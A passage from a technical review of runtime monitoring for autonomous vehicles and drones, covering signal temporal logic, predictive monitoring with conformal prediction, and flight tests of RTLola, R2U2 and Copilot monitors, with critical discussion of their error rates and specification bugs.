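Checking a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't guarantee that a system can keep complying. A car could obey every rule for the next three seconds and end up so close to a wall that it can no longer stop. Baird and Coogan therefore require each sequence to end in a set of states from which the system can comply forever. They prove that the specification will then always hold if the system starts in a state from which it can comply and the model of its motion is exact. The engineer has to find that set in advance, and the specification can refer only to a limited time ahead.

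The test system was a simulated point moving along a line. The point had to stay within 10 percent of position 1, but could leave this range for up to two seconds if it then stayed back inside it for two seconds. The controller always pushed the point forward at full strength. With one-second steps, the program repeatedly let the point stay at 1.1 for two seconds, jump to 2.1 for two seconds and return. Each correction took about 10 milliseconds with one-second steps and about 43 milliseconds with quarter-second steps.

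The point satisfied its specification exactly but used the whole allowance every time. A car with such a filter could also use all of any tolerance in a traffic rule, so an engineer who allows a lapse should limit its size and frequency as well as its duration. The guarantee is also the hardest of these to carry over to a road, where no model is exact and other drivers act independently. Baird and Coogan leave uncertainty in the system to future work.

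### When rules conflict

Sometimes no plan satisfies every rule. If a car can avoid a crash only by crossing a solid line, a true-or-false monitor rejects both the swerve and the crash. The ordinary score can favour the more dangerous plan. Suppose the swerve crosses the line by 0.5 metres, while in the collision the vehicles overlap by 0.3 metres. The scores are −0.5 and −0.3, so a program that maximises the score chooses the collision.

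One solution is to write exceptions into the rules, as the motorway formulas already do. For example, the ban on abrupt braking doesn't apply when the car has lost its safe distance. But someone has to foresee each conflict, and even with nine rules there are 36 pairs that could conflict.

The alternative is to rank the rules. Maierhofer and colleagues point to rulebooks, a 2019 proposal by Andrea Censi and others for ordering rules by importance. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes work on overtaking rules from Queensland that also sets priorities to handle exceptions and conflicts. With a strict ranking, a planner first minimises violations of the most important rule and uses the others only to choose among the remaining plans. It therefore chooses the swerve over the crash, however far the car has to cross the line.

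A strict ranking can also produce absurd results. If keeping a safe distance ranks above staying within solid lines, the planner will cross a line to gain ten centimetres of following distance. Giving each rule a weight avoids this, but then enough minor offences can outweigh a serious one. A compromise is to rank the rules strictly but ignore violations below a certain size, which requires another set of thresholds. Choosing them is partly a legal and ethical decision, so engineers shouldn't make it alone.

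The experiments on correcting plans hardly test any of this. Lin and colleagues require every repair to avoid collisions, but they rank the traffic rules equally. If the only way to avoid a crash is to cross a solid line, their program finds no repair and the fallback takes over. In their example with two broken rules, braking fixed both violations.

The T-junction in the REDriver tests comes closer to a real conflict. Traffic there was heavy, and Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop, which overrides the planned trajectory to prevent a crash. Sun and colleagues say this is why the improvement was small. The car may therefore have been right to stop in some of the runs that the monitor counted as unlawful.

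## Reaching a verdict before the run has ended

Unlike a planned trajectory, a flight in progress is incomplete. Twelve seconds into a landing, the requirement to hold position may already have been met or broken, or it may still depend on the rest of the flight.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

Computer scientists call the part of a run recorded so far a *prefix*. They classify prefixes by what can still follow:

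- After a *good* prefix, every possible continuation satisfies the formula.
- After a *bad* prefix, every possible continuation violates it.
- An *ugly* prefix can never become good or bad, however long the run continues.

*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) credits the concepts of good and bad prefixes to Kupferman and Vardi. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) says that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart added ugly prefixes. In three-valued linear temporal logic, the verdict is true for a good prefix, false for a bad one and undecided for any other.

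A verdict can be undecided even when the prefix isn't ugly. The earlier formula (not *atB*) until *atA* requires an aircraft to reach waypoint A before B. The verdict is undecided while the aircraft has reached neither, and becomes true if it reaches A first or false if it reaches B first. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) describes a procedure that turns such a formula into a state machine. This formula needs only three states (waiting, true and false), so the monitor doesn't have to store a record of the flight.

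No prefix of a run can settle "always eventually *p*", or □◇*p*. Suppose a drone must keep returning to radio contact with its ground station, with no limit on the gaps. After any prefix, even one with a thousand contacts, the drone might stay in contact forever, which satisfies the formula, or never make contact again, which violates it, so every prefix is ugly. An offline monitor can reach a verdict because, on a finished recording, the formula only requires contact in the last state. A live monitor can't use this test because it doesn't know which state will be the last.

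Schirmer calls a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. "Land within ten seconds", ◇[0,10 s] *landed*, is monitorable. The verdict becomes true as soon as the aircraft lands, say after seven seconds, or false if it is still flying after ten. When operators are nested, their time limits add up, so a requirement that a helicopter begin a five-second hold within 30 seconds gets a verdict after 35 seconds at the latest. The verdict can become true much earlier, but it can't become false before 30 seconds, because until then the helicopter could still begin a hold in time.

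Adding a deadline also makes the radio rule monitorable. The formula □◇[0,60 s] *contact* becomes false after any minute without contact, although it can't become true while the mission continues. Changing the logic is less reliable. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* examines a variant of LTL with a different definition of truth, which makes some unmonitorable formulas monitorable but makes some monitorable ones unmonitorable.

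If a requirement has no deadline, a four-valued verdict gives more information. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes how it splits "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". Suppose every command to climb must eventually lead to a climb. While a command is outstanding, the verdict is presumably false. Once the aircraft has climbed, the verdict becomes presumably true and stays so until the next command. Neither verdict is a probability, so if the engine has just failed but no command is outstanding, the verdict is still presumably true.

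### Bounds on the final score

The robustness score of an unfinished run is also unknown, but a monitor can often put bounds on it. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) replace the single score with an interval from the lowest to the highest score that any continuation could produce. The run will satisfy the formula if the whole interval is above zero and violate it if the whole interval is below zero.

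Suppose a helicopter must stay within its limits for three samples, and its margins so far are 0.5 and 1. The final score will be the smallest of the three margins. It can't exceed 0.5 but could be arbitrarily low, so the interval of possible scores runs from −∞ to 0.5. A third margin of 0.8 would give a score of 0.5, and one of −0.2 would give −0.2. If the second margin had been −0.3, the upper end of the interval would be −0.3, and the monitor could report a failure without waiting for the third sample.

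"Eventually" gives a lower bound instead of an upper one. If the helicopter has to be within its limits in only one of the three samples, the same two margins guarantee a score of at least 1, with no upper bound until the third sample arrives.

The hold combines both operators. Take the earlier log of six samples and require a three-sample hold that starts no later than sample 4:

| After sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
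|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (m) | −3 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Lowest possible score | −∞ | −∞ | −3 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Highest possible score | +∞ | +∞ | +∞ | 1 | 0.2 |

The score is final after sample 5, although the deadline allows one more. The hold in samples 3 to 5 scored 0.2, and the only unfinished hold can't score higher because it also contains sample 5.

These intervals allow for any continuation, including ones the helicopter could not fly. Knowing how the vehicle can move narrows them. If the margin can fall by at most 0.7 between samples, then after margins of 0.5 and 1, the third must be at least 0.3. The interval shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.5, so the monitor can return a verdict of true one sample early. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses models of the system to monitor formulas with nested operators.

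Once an "always" formula has failed, the interval doesn't show later violations that are smaller than the worst so far. After a margin of −0.3, the upper end stays at or below −0.3, so the interval doesn't change if the helicopter recovers and then breaks the limit by 0.1. An engineer who wants an alarm for each new violation has to restart the monitor or also watch the current margin.

### Following a tree while the vehicle moves

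Temporal behavior trees add another unknown, because a live monitor can't tell when one phase should end and the next begin. Take the tree Seq(◇*behind*, □[0,1] *behind*), a small version of the landing in which the helicopter arrives at the hold point and then stays there for two samples:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the hold point | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

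The complete trace satisfies the tree because a cut after sample 4 puts the arrival in the first phase and leaves samples 5 and 6 as the hold. But if the monitor ends the first phase on arrival at sample 2, the hold has to cover samples 3 and 4, and the hold fails. An offline algorithm finds the right cut by trying every one. A live monitor has to be able to undo its earlier choice, so in the worst case it must track every possible cut.

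For true-or-false verdicts, Schirmer suggests turning each leaf into a state machine and linking the machines so that the monitor can follow all alternatives at once. Alternatives that reach the same state can merge, so their number doesn't grow with the length of the flight. Scores are harder because two alternatives in the same state may have different scores. A hold of 1,001 samples could have started at any recent sample, so up to 1,000 unfinished holds may each need a value. Schirmer treats live monitoring of trees as an open problem, but he describes two ways to simplify it.

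One option is for the controller to report which leaf is active. The monitor then only has to start and stop a separate check for each phase, which RTLola can already do. But this loses the independence from the controller that made segmentation useful for investigating a faulty one. If the controller reports the hold while the helicopter is still three metres away, the monitor reports a failed hold, even if a slightly later cut would have given a pass. If the controller never reports the descent, the monitor doesn't check it. The method also needs a controller that works in phases, so it wouldn't suit the flights by novice drone pilots.

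The alternative is a *greedy* monitor, which moves to the next leaf as soon as the current one succeeds. It needs no help from the controller, but it can't undo a move. In the six-sample example, it reports a failure at sample 4 on a trace that satisfies the tree. It also never moves past a leaf such as "always keep clear of obstacles", which can't succeed before the run ends. Every phase except the last therefore needs a formula that can become true during the run, such as one that requires a condition to hold for a fixed time.

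*A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer, 2026) extends the greedy approach by translating the tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place when certain conditions hold. A token marks each active leaf, and a three-valued monitor checks the leaf's formula. If the verdict becomes true, the token moves on. A parallel node waits until it has collected enough tokens. If the verdict becomes false, the net resets the leaf so the vehicle can try again.

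In the example, the reset corrects the greedy monitor's mistake, because the net accepts samples 5 and 6 after the broken hold at sample 4. But the net can also accept a trace that the tree rejects. If the tree is just the two-sample hold, the hold must start at the first sample. A helicopter that is out of position at sample 1 and in position at samples 2 and 3 fails the tree, yet the net resets after sample 1 and reports success. Schmeil and colleagues acknowledge that the net and the tree can disagree when a leaf can be violated. They agree if every leaf has the form "eventually *p*". The translation also leaves out the timeout and repeat nodes, so deadlines have to go into the leaves.

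A second chance does little harm when the net is used as intended, to reward a learning program for each completed step. Schmeil and colleagues tested the net in five simulated grid worlds where an agent had to find keys, move obstacles and open doors. In the harder mazes, the program learned the task with rewards from the tree but failed with the standard reward alone. These results show that the net gives useful guidance, but the tests didn't measure how often its verdicts match those of the exact algorithm, and none involved flight.

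Schirmer plans future work on a "best-effort" monitor that would report when a robot moves on without fully completing a task. It would also list every attempt at a fallback, whereas segmentation reports only the best one. If a helicopter abandoned a straight-in approach and landed diagonally, the report would include the abandoned approach.

### Forecasting the rest of the run

A bad prefix often comes too late to be useful. "Stay above 750 metres" becomes false only when the aircraft is already too low. *Predictive monitoring* uses a model to forecast the rest of the trajectory and evaluates the formula on the forecast. The verdict comes earlier but can be wrong, so the monitor also needs an estimate of how reliable the forecast is.

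Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, calculate this from past errors. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the errors of any forecasting model into a margin that holds with a chosen probability. In their simpler version, which they call direct, it works as follows:

1. Record many runs under the same conditions. Train the forecasting model on some of them and keep the others for calibration.
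2. Cut each calibration run off at the same moment, forecast the rest, and calculate the robustness score of the result.
3. Subtract the score that the run really achieved. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. With *K* calibration runs and an allowed error rate δ, take the error at position (*K* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This is the margin *C*.
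5. During a new run, subtract *C* from the forecast score. The real score will be at least this high with probability 1 − δ.

With 199 calibration runs and an error rate of 5 percent, the position is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so *C* is the 190th smallest error. The only assumption is that the new run comes from the same conditions as the others. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 190 in 200 chance of being among the lowest 190.

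If the 190th error is 0.3 metres, a forecast score of 0.5 guarantees a real score of at least 0.2 with 95 percent probability. A forecast of 0.2 guarantees only −0.1, so the monitor can't give an assurance. A poor forecasting model widens the margin but doesn't invalidate it. With fewer than 19 runs, the required position lies beyond the end of the list of errors, so there is no finite margin.

The direct method doesn't identify which condition is likely to fail. Lindemann and colleagues therefore also offer an indirect method, which puts a margin around the forecast position at each future step and calculates the worst score within those margins. To keep the overall error rate at 5 percent over 200 steps, they allow each step an error rate of 0.025 percent. This requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, and with the 5,680 they used for an aircraft, the margin at each step is the largest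 error in the set.

### Tests on a simulated aircraft and car

The aircraft was a simulated F-16 performing a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. At a fixed moment, the monitor had to predict whether the aircraft would stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. The forecasting model, a neural network trained on 1,520 runs, used only the altitude up to that moment.

The car drove through a long left turn in the CARLA simulator under one of two neural-network controllers. One had learned by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function, a mathematical condition designed to keep a system in a safe region. The car had to stay near the centre of its lane. Under a separate rule, if it strayed, it had to return within five seconds and then stay close for another five. CARLA runs in real time, which makes data slow to collect, so each controller had only 200 calibration runs.

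Both tests allowed an error rate of 5 percent. The table gives the results of the direct method in 100 test runs per row:

| Vehicle and rule | Forecast error within the margin | No false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, minimum altitude | 96 | 100 |
| Car trained by imitation, lane centre | 95 | 99 |
| Car with barrier function, lane centre | 95 | 100 |
| Car trained by imitation, return to centre | 98 | 99 |
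| Car with barrier function, return to centre | 92 | 98 |

The middle column agrees well with the promised 95 percent, and a result of 92 is within normal chance variation for 100 runs. The last column is less informative because a run counts as a success there if the monitor gave no assurance, so a monitor that never gave one would score 100 in every row. Lindemann and colleagues don't report how many safe runs received an assurance or how many violations the monitor caught in advance. An engineer would need both figures to choose an alarm threshold.

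### What the 95 percent covers

The probability is an average over all runs and all possible sets of calibration runs, so it isn't guaranteed for each type of flight. If one flight in five is gusty, the margin could hold in 80 percent of the gusty flights and almost 99 percent of the calm ones, and the average would still be 95 percent. Calibrating separately for gusty weather would fix this, but the engineer would need enough gusty runs.

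Assurances can also fail more than 5 percent of the time, because the 5 percent limit applies to the share of *all* runs that receive an assurance and then fail. If the monitor gives an assurance in only one run in five, up to a quarter of the assured runs could fail without breaking the guarantee.

In the F-16 experiment, the monitor made its forecast at one fixed moment in each run. A monitor that makes a new forecast every second has a 5 percent chance of error each time, so the chance of at least one error during the flight is higher. An engineer can avoid this by ranking the largest errors from each calibration run instead, though this widens the margin. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports results for both kinds of calibration, at a random time and over a whole episode, with an error rate of 10 percent.

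A single forecast also works badly when there are several distinct possible outcomes. If a helicopter may either land or go around, a forecast halfway between the two will be wrong in both cases, and the large errors will widen the margin for every run. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) addresses this problem.

### When conditions change

The guarantee fails if the vehicle operates under different conditions from the calibration runs. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues show this in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), using the altitude of a simulated F-16. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet to the calibration runs and 3.5 feet to the test runs. Even this small change made the ordinary margin miss its 80 percent target.

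They widen the margin according to how much the conditions may change. They measure the change by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If the distance is at most 0.02, the new conditions can raise the margin's failure rate by at most two percentage points. To stay within 5 percent, the margin may then fail in at most 3 percent of cases under the old conditions. With 199 calibration runs, this means taking the 194th smallest error instead of the 190th.

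In the F-16 example, Zhao and colleagues allowed for a distance of 0.142. Their formula moves the margin from the 1,601st to the 1,885th smallest of 2,000 errors, and the monitor reached its target with this wider margin. Their versions of the indirect method reached it without the correction because those versions already had wide margins.

The correction fails once the distance reaches the allowed error rate, because no finite margin is then enough, however many calibration runs there are. Even a small shift can exceed this limit. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, a simulated robot arm picks up a box that starts at a random point in a 20-centimetre square. For the test runs, they moved the square one centimetre along each axis. That alone makes the distance between the two distributions of starting positions almost 0.1, about twice the limit for a 5 percent error rate.

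They avoid this problem by measuring the distance between the forecast errors instead of the whole trajectories, which can't be larger and is often smaller. They estimated it from 800 runs under each set of conditions. But an engineer with 800 runs under the new conditions could calibrate the monitor on those without the correction. The correction is most useful when such runs are scarce, but then the engineer has to guess the distance.

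*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of vehicles and to requirements in STREL, the logic of distances and connections. In its drone-swarm simulator, conditions change because one drone deliberately ignores the common control strategy. This is harder to handle than extra noise because a hostile drone can change its behaviour after the engineer has estimated the distance between the old and new conditions.

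## Monitors tested on board aircraft

A monitor on board an aircraft, like any online monitor, needs known limits on its memory use and reaction time. It must also handle sensor readings that arrive at different rates, and sometimes late or not at all. It must not interfere with the aircraft's operation, because slowing down the flight controller, for example, could cause an accident.

### A height limit in RTLola

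RTLola, the stream language that expressed the climb rule in three lines, addresses each of these needs. An altitude check from Schirmer looks like this with shorter names:

```
input height: Float32
output recent @1Hz := height.aggregate(over: 2s, using: avg).defaults(to: 0.0)
output tooHigh @height := height > 200.0 or recent.hold(or: 0.0) > 180.0
trigger tooHigh "Descend"
```

The first line declares the altimeter readings, in metres, as an input. The second averages the readings from the last two seconds, once a second. The third runs whenever a new reading arrives, and is true if that reading is above 200 metres or the latest average is above 180 metres. The fourth sends the warning.

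The faster the aircraft climbs, the less early warning the average gives. In a steady climb, a two-second average lags one second behind the height. At 5 metres per second, the average passes 180 metres when the aircraft is at 185, which gives a warning two to three seconds before the aircraft reaches 200. At 20 metres per second, the average passes 180 only as the aircraft reaches 200, so there is no early warning.

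A single bad reading above 200 metres also sets off the alarm. Schirmer shows an alternative that warns only after more than ten consecutive readings above the limit. At 50 readings a second, this delays a genuine warning by about a fifth of a second.

The default values matter when data are missing. If the altimeter stops working, the average falls to its default of zero, as if the aircraft were on the ground. The third line doesn't run, because no reading arrives to start it, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the aircraft's height is unknown. Schirmer's timer for reaching a waypoint has a safer default, because without position data it keeps running and eventually raises an alarm.

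A separate rule can detect missing data. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) includes one that reports a violation when the satellite receiver delivers fewer than ten readings in three seconds. In that set-up, however, the monitor can report such a timed check only when the next data arrive, so if the whole data link went silent, the alarm would be delayed until data arrived again.

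### Memory limits and reconfigurable chips

*A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains how to calculate a monitor's memory use from the specification alone. The tool draws a graph with a point for each stream and an arrow from each stream to every stream it reads. A number on each arrow shows which value is read, with 0 for the current value, −1 for the one before, and so on. For each stream, the monitor must keep enough old values to cover the furthest look back. A counter of high readings uses its own previous value, so the monitor keeps one old value. A frozen-sensor check that compares six consecutive readings needs five old values.

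The same graph reveals ill-defined specifications. If the numbers around a loop add up to zero, a stream depends on its own present value. For example, the tool rejects *s* = *s*, which has many solutions, and *s* = not *s*, which has none.

Time windows need a different calculation because the number of readings in two seconds can vary. For the average in the height check, the monitor needs only four numbers, a sum and a count for each of the two seconds, however often the altimeter reports.

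An RTLola specification can run in an interpreter, which is convenient during development, or be compiled into Rust code or a circuit design. Engineers load the circuit design onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable internal connections. The longest path through the circuit limits the monitor's reaction time, so engineers do not have to find the worst-case running time of a program, which is difficult. The chip shares no memory or processor time with the flight controller, and it can compute independent streams simultaneously.

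DLR and its partners have tested monitors written in RTLola, or its predecessor Lola, in the following settings:

| Aircraft | What the monitor checked | Where it ran | Type of test | Could it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTIS research drones | position jumps, flight phases, landing time | desktop, then flight computer | logs, then test rig | no |
| superARTIS helicopter | geofence, agreement between sensors | FPGA | replayed logs, then flight | no |
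| VoloDrone cargo drone | flight phases, geofence | ground station | flight | no, it informed the remote pilot |
| Three cargo aircraft designs | geofence | simulator | simulation | yes, it ended the flight |
| DLR drone | flight path, progress between waypoints | on board | flight | no |
| 15.5 kg hexacopter | detections of people | on-board companion computer | flight | it could reject detections but not control the flight |

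### ARTIS: from logs to the flight computer

For *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2017), Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues interviewed the engineers responsible for each part of the ARTIS software and wrote the specifications with them. One specification reports a jump in the drone's satellite-navigation position if two successive positions are over a metre farther apart than the drone could have travelled at its measured speed. Another finds phases in which the speed barely changes for three seconds, and a third gives the drone 20 seconds to land.

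On an ordinary computer, the monitor processed logs of up to 15 minutes within seconds and used less than 1.5 megabytes of memory. The researchers then ran it on a real flight computer connected to a simulated world. The navigation and control programs, which run 50 times a second, stayed on schedule with up to three monitors running beside them. When the monitors processed readings in batches of 100, the programs' average rates rose to as much as 50.3 times a second, so the bursts of work disturbed the timing slightly.

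These tests did not reveal an error in the fuel warning. The printed specification calculates the share of fuel already used but treats it as the share remaining, so it would give every low-fuel warning at take-off and none as the tank emptied. The landing alarm can't work as printed either. It requires a timer to exceed 20 seconds while the drone is in the landing state, but the specification holds that timer at zero in that state. Replaying a log with a 30-second landing would have exposed the mistake.

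Schirmer later built a tool, SpecVerifier, to find such errors. The engineer adds a statement that should always be true, such as "once the fuel is below half, it stays below half", and a logic solver searches for inputs that make it false. The tool found the fuel error and others in four of ten DLR specifications that had passed tests on logs and in simulation. In a fifth specification, a vote on which sensor to trust could select two sensors at once. According to Schirmer, the errors would have led to undetected failures in flight. The tool can find only errors that contradict a statement the engineer has added.

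### superARTIS: a monitor on its own chip

Baumeister and colleagues used an FPGA to monitor superARTIS, a helicopter with a take-off weight of up to 85 kilograms. The monitor received its data from the existing flight logger, so the aircraft needed few changes. They compiled three specifications: a geofence (a virtual boundary around the permitted area), a plausibility check on satellite data, and a comparison of the satellite receiver with the motion sensors.

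None of the three specifications needed more than 600 bytes of memory or 2.1 watts of power. The limiting factor was the chip's logic. Each specification used about half of it or more, so an aircraft that needed all three at once would probably need a larger chip.

The geofence check tests whether a line between the last two recorded positions crosses any side of the boundary. The chip tested all twelve sides at once. On the replayed log of a reconnaissance flight, it detected all twelve crossings.

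This method detects when the aircraft crosses the boundary but doesn't check whether it is inside. If the monitor restarted while the aircraft was outside, it would give no alarm until the aircraft crossed the boundary again. The formula also counts a crossing only if it falls strictly between two corners, so it would miss a path that passes exactly through a corner.

For the satellite checks, the researchers used data recorded as they pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed yard. Reflected signals caused errors of up to 1.5 metres per second in the measured speed. The monitor reported 113 violations from the satellite receiver alone and 36 disagreements between the receiver and the motion sensors. Many had the same cause, such as too few satellites in range, so the totals don't show how many separate faults there were. A pilot would struggle to use 149 separate messages.

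Comparing sensors can also create false alarms. A simplified rule in the paper calculates position from acceleration and allows it to differ from the satellite position by up to half a metre. A constant acceleration error of only 0.01 metres per second squared would produce a half-metre position error in ten seconds. The full specification avoids this build-up by comparing ten-second averages of changes in speed.

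The 2020 paper gives results only from replayed logs and describes the flight test as upcoming. Schirmer's thesis reports that the chip flew on superARTIS and the flight validated the geofence specification, but it gives no detection figures from the flight.

### Volocopter: one specification, four environments

Volocopter, a German manufacturer of electric multi-rotor aircraft, worked with DLR and the developers of RTLola for three years. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how they tested monitors first on log files, then on simulated systems, then on the real flight hardware in a simulated world, and finally on flights of the VoloDrone, which can carry 200 kilograms. Because each stage delivered data in a different format, the team put a translation layer around the monitor and left the specification unchanged, so that changing the connection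 to the aircraft couldn't introduce errors into the specification.

One specification required a backup in an outside supplier's remote-control system to take over within 200 milliseconds of the main controller losing its connection. The monitor starts a timer when the connection drops and reports a violation if the timer runs out before the backup takes over. Another specification checked the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft against a second sensor, because an attacker can fake those broadcasts.

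The geofence specification now also estimated the distance and time to a possible breach, which gave the pilot a chance to turn before crossing the boundary. In flight, the monitor ran in the ground station and informed the remote pilot. Automatic responses were a possible next step. Some of the monitors were never flight-tested, and the paper doesn't report how often the others gave correct or false warnings.

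### Ending a flight in simulation

DLR's ALAADy project studied automated aircraft carrying up to a tonne of cargo over unpopulated land. In its simulator, the monitor could end the flight when the aircraft crossed a geofence. Two of the three designs were fixed-wing aircraft, which then released a parachute. The third was a gyrocopter, which cut its engine and spiralled down under its freely turning rotor.

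Schirmer provoked fence crossings to find out how much empty ground each aircraft needed beyond the fence. The crossings occurred in left turns, right turns and straight flight, at heights of 60, 100 and 140 metres and in winds of up to 12.4 metres per second. The parachute designs always came down within their 400-metre buffer. The gyrocopter sometimes overran its 1,200-metre buffer, especially when it flew straight at the fence with a strong tailwind.

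In those runs, the monitor triggered the termination, but the aircraft still came down outside the permitted area. A correct verdict is therefore useful only if the response still works when the monitor triggers it. Schirmer suggests a ban on flights in strong wind or a larger buffer, but a larger buffer leaves less room to fly. In an example from FencyCreator, DLR's tool for generating geofence specifications from a map, increasing one buffer from 170 to 250 metres split the flying area into disconnected pieces.

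The result also depends on the simulator. Schirmer notes that it isn't qualified for safety evidence, so engineers would have to check the results by other means.

### Following a path in flight

Another DLR monitor flew on board a drone with a mission of ten waypoints. It checked whether the drone stayed within ten metres of the planned path, and allowed it 30 seconds to come within five metres of the next waypoint. A drone that hovered on the path or flew it backwards would pass the first check but fail the second.

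The drone stayed within ten metres throughout the mission. But it took too long to get from waypoint 3 to waypoint 4, and it never came within five metres of waypoint 9, the last one. The autopilot still treated the mission as complete and sent the drone home, so it evidently used a looser definition of "reached" than the monitor. Schirmer concludes that the monitor worked as intended. The flight can't show whether the two alarms pointed to real problems or to limits that were too tight, because nobody had defined an acceptable flight in advance.

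### Checking a learned person detector

A drone that lands by itself must detect any people on the landing site. DLR flew a hexacopter over mannequins, using a neural network to detect people in camera images about three times a second. The monitor compared each detection with data from a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A conventional program searched the lidar images for compact objects, or "blobs", about 20 times a second.

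For each box that the network drew around a supposed person, the monitor checked whether any blob from the last 200 milliseconds fitted entirely inside it. The ground station displayed the box in cyan if one did and in pink, as a false detection, if none did. The monitor deleted each blob after 200 milliseconds so that old ones did not fill its memory.

This check can remove false detections, but it can't find a person the network has missed, because there is no box to check. For a landing, a missed person is the more dangerous error. The monitor could even make this error more likely, because it would reject a correct detection if the lidar program merged the person with a nearby wall and produced a blob too large for the box. It would also confirm a false detection if there were a rubbish bin inside the box. Schirmer also notes that the conversion between lidar and camera coordinates works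 only within a certain range of heights.

He concludes that monitoring improved the system's performance, but the thesis supports this with only two images, one of two confirmed people and one of a rejected false detection, and gives no error rates. The flight controller was separate, but the monitor ran on the same companion computer as the network, so it was less isolated than the chip on superARTIS.

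A monitor can instead check whether the network is working in suitable conditions, known as its *operational design domain*. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to air taxis and drones. *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain* (Torens, Schirmer and Durak) describes how a system can turn a learned component on or off depending on whether those conditions hold. This can prevent some missed detections, for example by disabling a camera-based detector at night, but it can't catch an error made in suitable conditions.

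### R2U2 and a runway centreline

R2U2, which evaluates formulas in mission-time temporal logic, can also estimate probable causes of a fault and process signals before checking them. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) uses R2U2 with a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading error.

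A separate statistical program first searched for conditions in which the network fails. With a permitted deviation of 40 feet, results were satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than the training images, and later ones contained the aircraft's shadow. Many spots of dirt on the lens did no harm, but one near the horizon or the front wheel could make the network fail.

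The researchers turned this into a monitor. A conventional program finds the dark spot, and a second one compares its position with a map of the risky areas. Temporal formulas then filter out brief disturbances and check whether the problem persists. If it does, the aircraft could switch to a simpler way of estimating its position, or stop and call an operator. Ordinary code performs most of the difficult analysis, and the formulas handle only its timing.

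The timing can still go wrong. To catch a heading error above 10 degrees that lasts too long, the paper gives the formula

□((|*he*| > 10°) U[0,9 s] (|*he*| ≤ 8°))

where *he* is the heading error. At 9 degrees, neither condition holds, so the formula fails at once. An aircraft recovering from a large error would set off the alarm on its way back to the centreline. The formula □(|*he*| > 10° → ◇[0,9 s] |*he*| ≤ 8°) avoids this.

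All the results come from the X-Plane flight simulator, and the paper doesn't report how often the monitor missed a dangerous obstruction or raised a false alarm. R2U2 has also run on separate hardware aboard drones.

### Copilot in NASA's drone software

NASA's ICAROUS software helps drones fly beyond the operator's sight. It avoids obstacles and other aircraft, and plans manoeuvres when a conflict is near. Dutle and colleagues designed a way to add monitors to it from requirements written in FRET's structured English. Copilot turns each requirement into C code that runs in a predictable time without requesting extra memory. Another tool, Ogma, generates the program that connects the monitor to the drone's data.

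The monitor alerts the operator, who can then return the drone to a safe state. For the rule about keeping 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from other aircraft, the alert comes only after the separation has been lost. Two aircraft approaching each other at 100 feet per second would then be 2.5 seconds apart, leaving the operator very little time to respond. Using a larger distance would give more warning but also cause more unnecessary alerts.

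The design also poses a practical difficulty because each new requirement needs new code, while operators normally install ICAROUS once and change only its settings between flights. The team suggests installing common monitors in advance and letting operators adjust the monitors' limits. The 2020 paper describes work in progress and reports no flights.

### Simple limits and unknown error rates

Most of the properties in these tests limit one quantity or compare readings from two sensors, sometimes with a timer. The waypoint mission comes closest to a staged manoeuvre, but it is easier to monitor than the ship landing because each stage ends at a fixed point. None of the flights tested a rule like "hold behind the moving ship for five seconds, then move above the deck".

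Even for simple limits, the tests don't establish the two most important error rates, which are how often the monitor misses a violation and how often it raises a false alarm. Detecting all twelve crossings is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 78 percent. That figure assumes the crossings were independent, which may not hold because they all came from one flight. To show with the same confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 flight hours, engineers would need about 3,000 hours without one. A monitor that only warns may be useful with a higher false-alarm rate, but false alarms from one that can end a flight would needlessly destroy or damage aircraft.

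The superARTIS geofence test compared the monitor's verdicts with the same logged positions that the monitor had received. If the satellite position was wrong, a verdict could agree with the log and still be wrong about the aircraft. A second, more accurate position record would reveal such errors.

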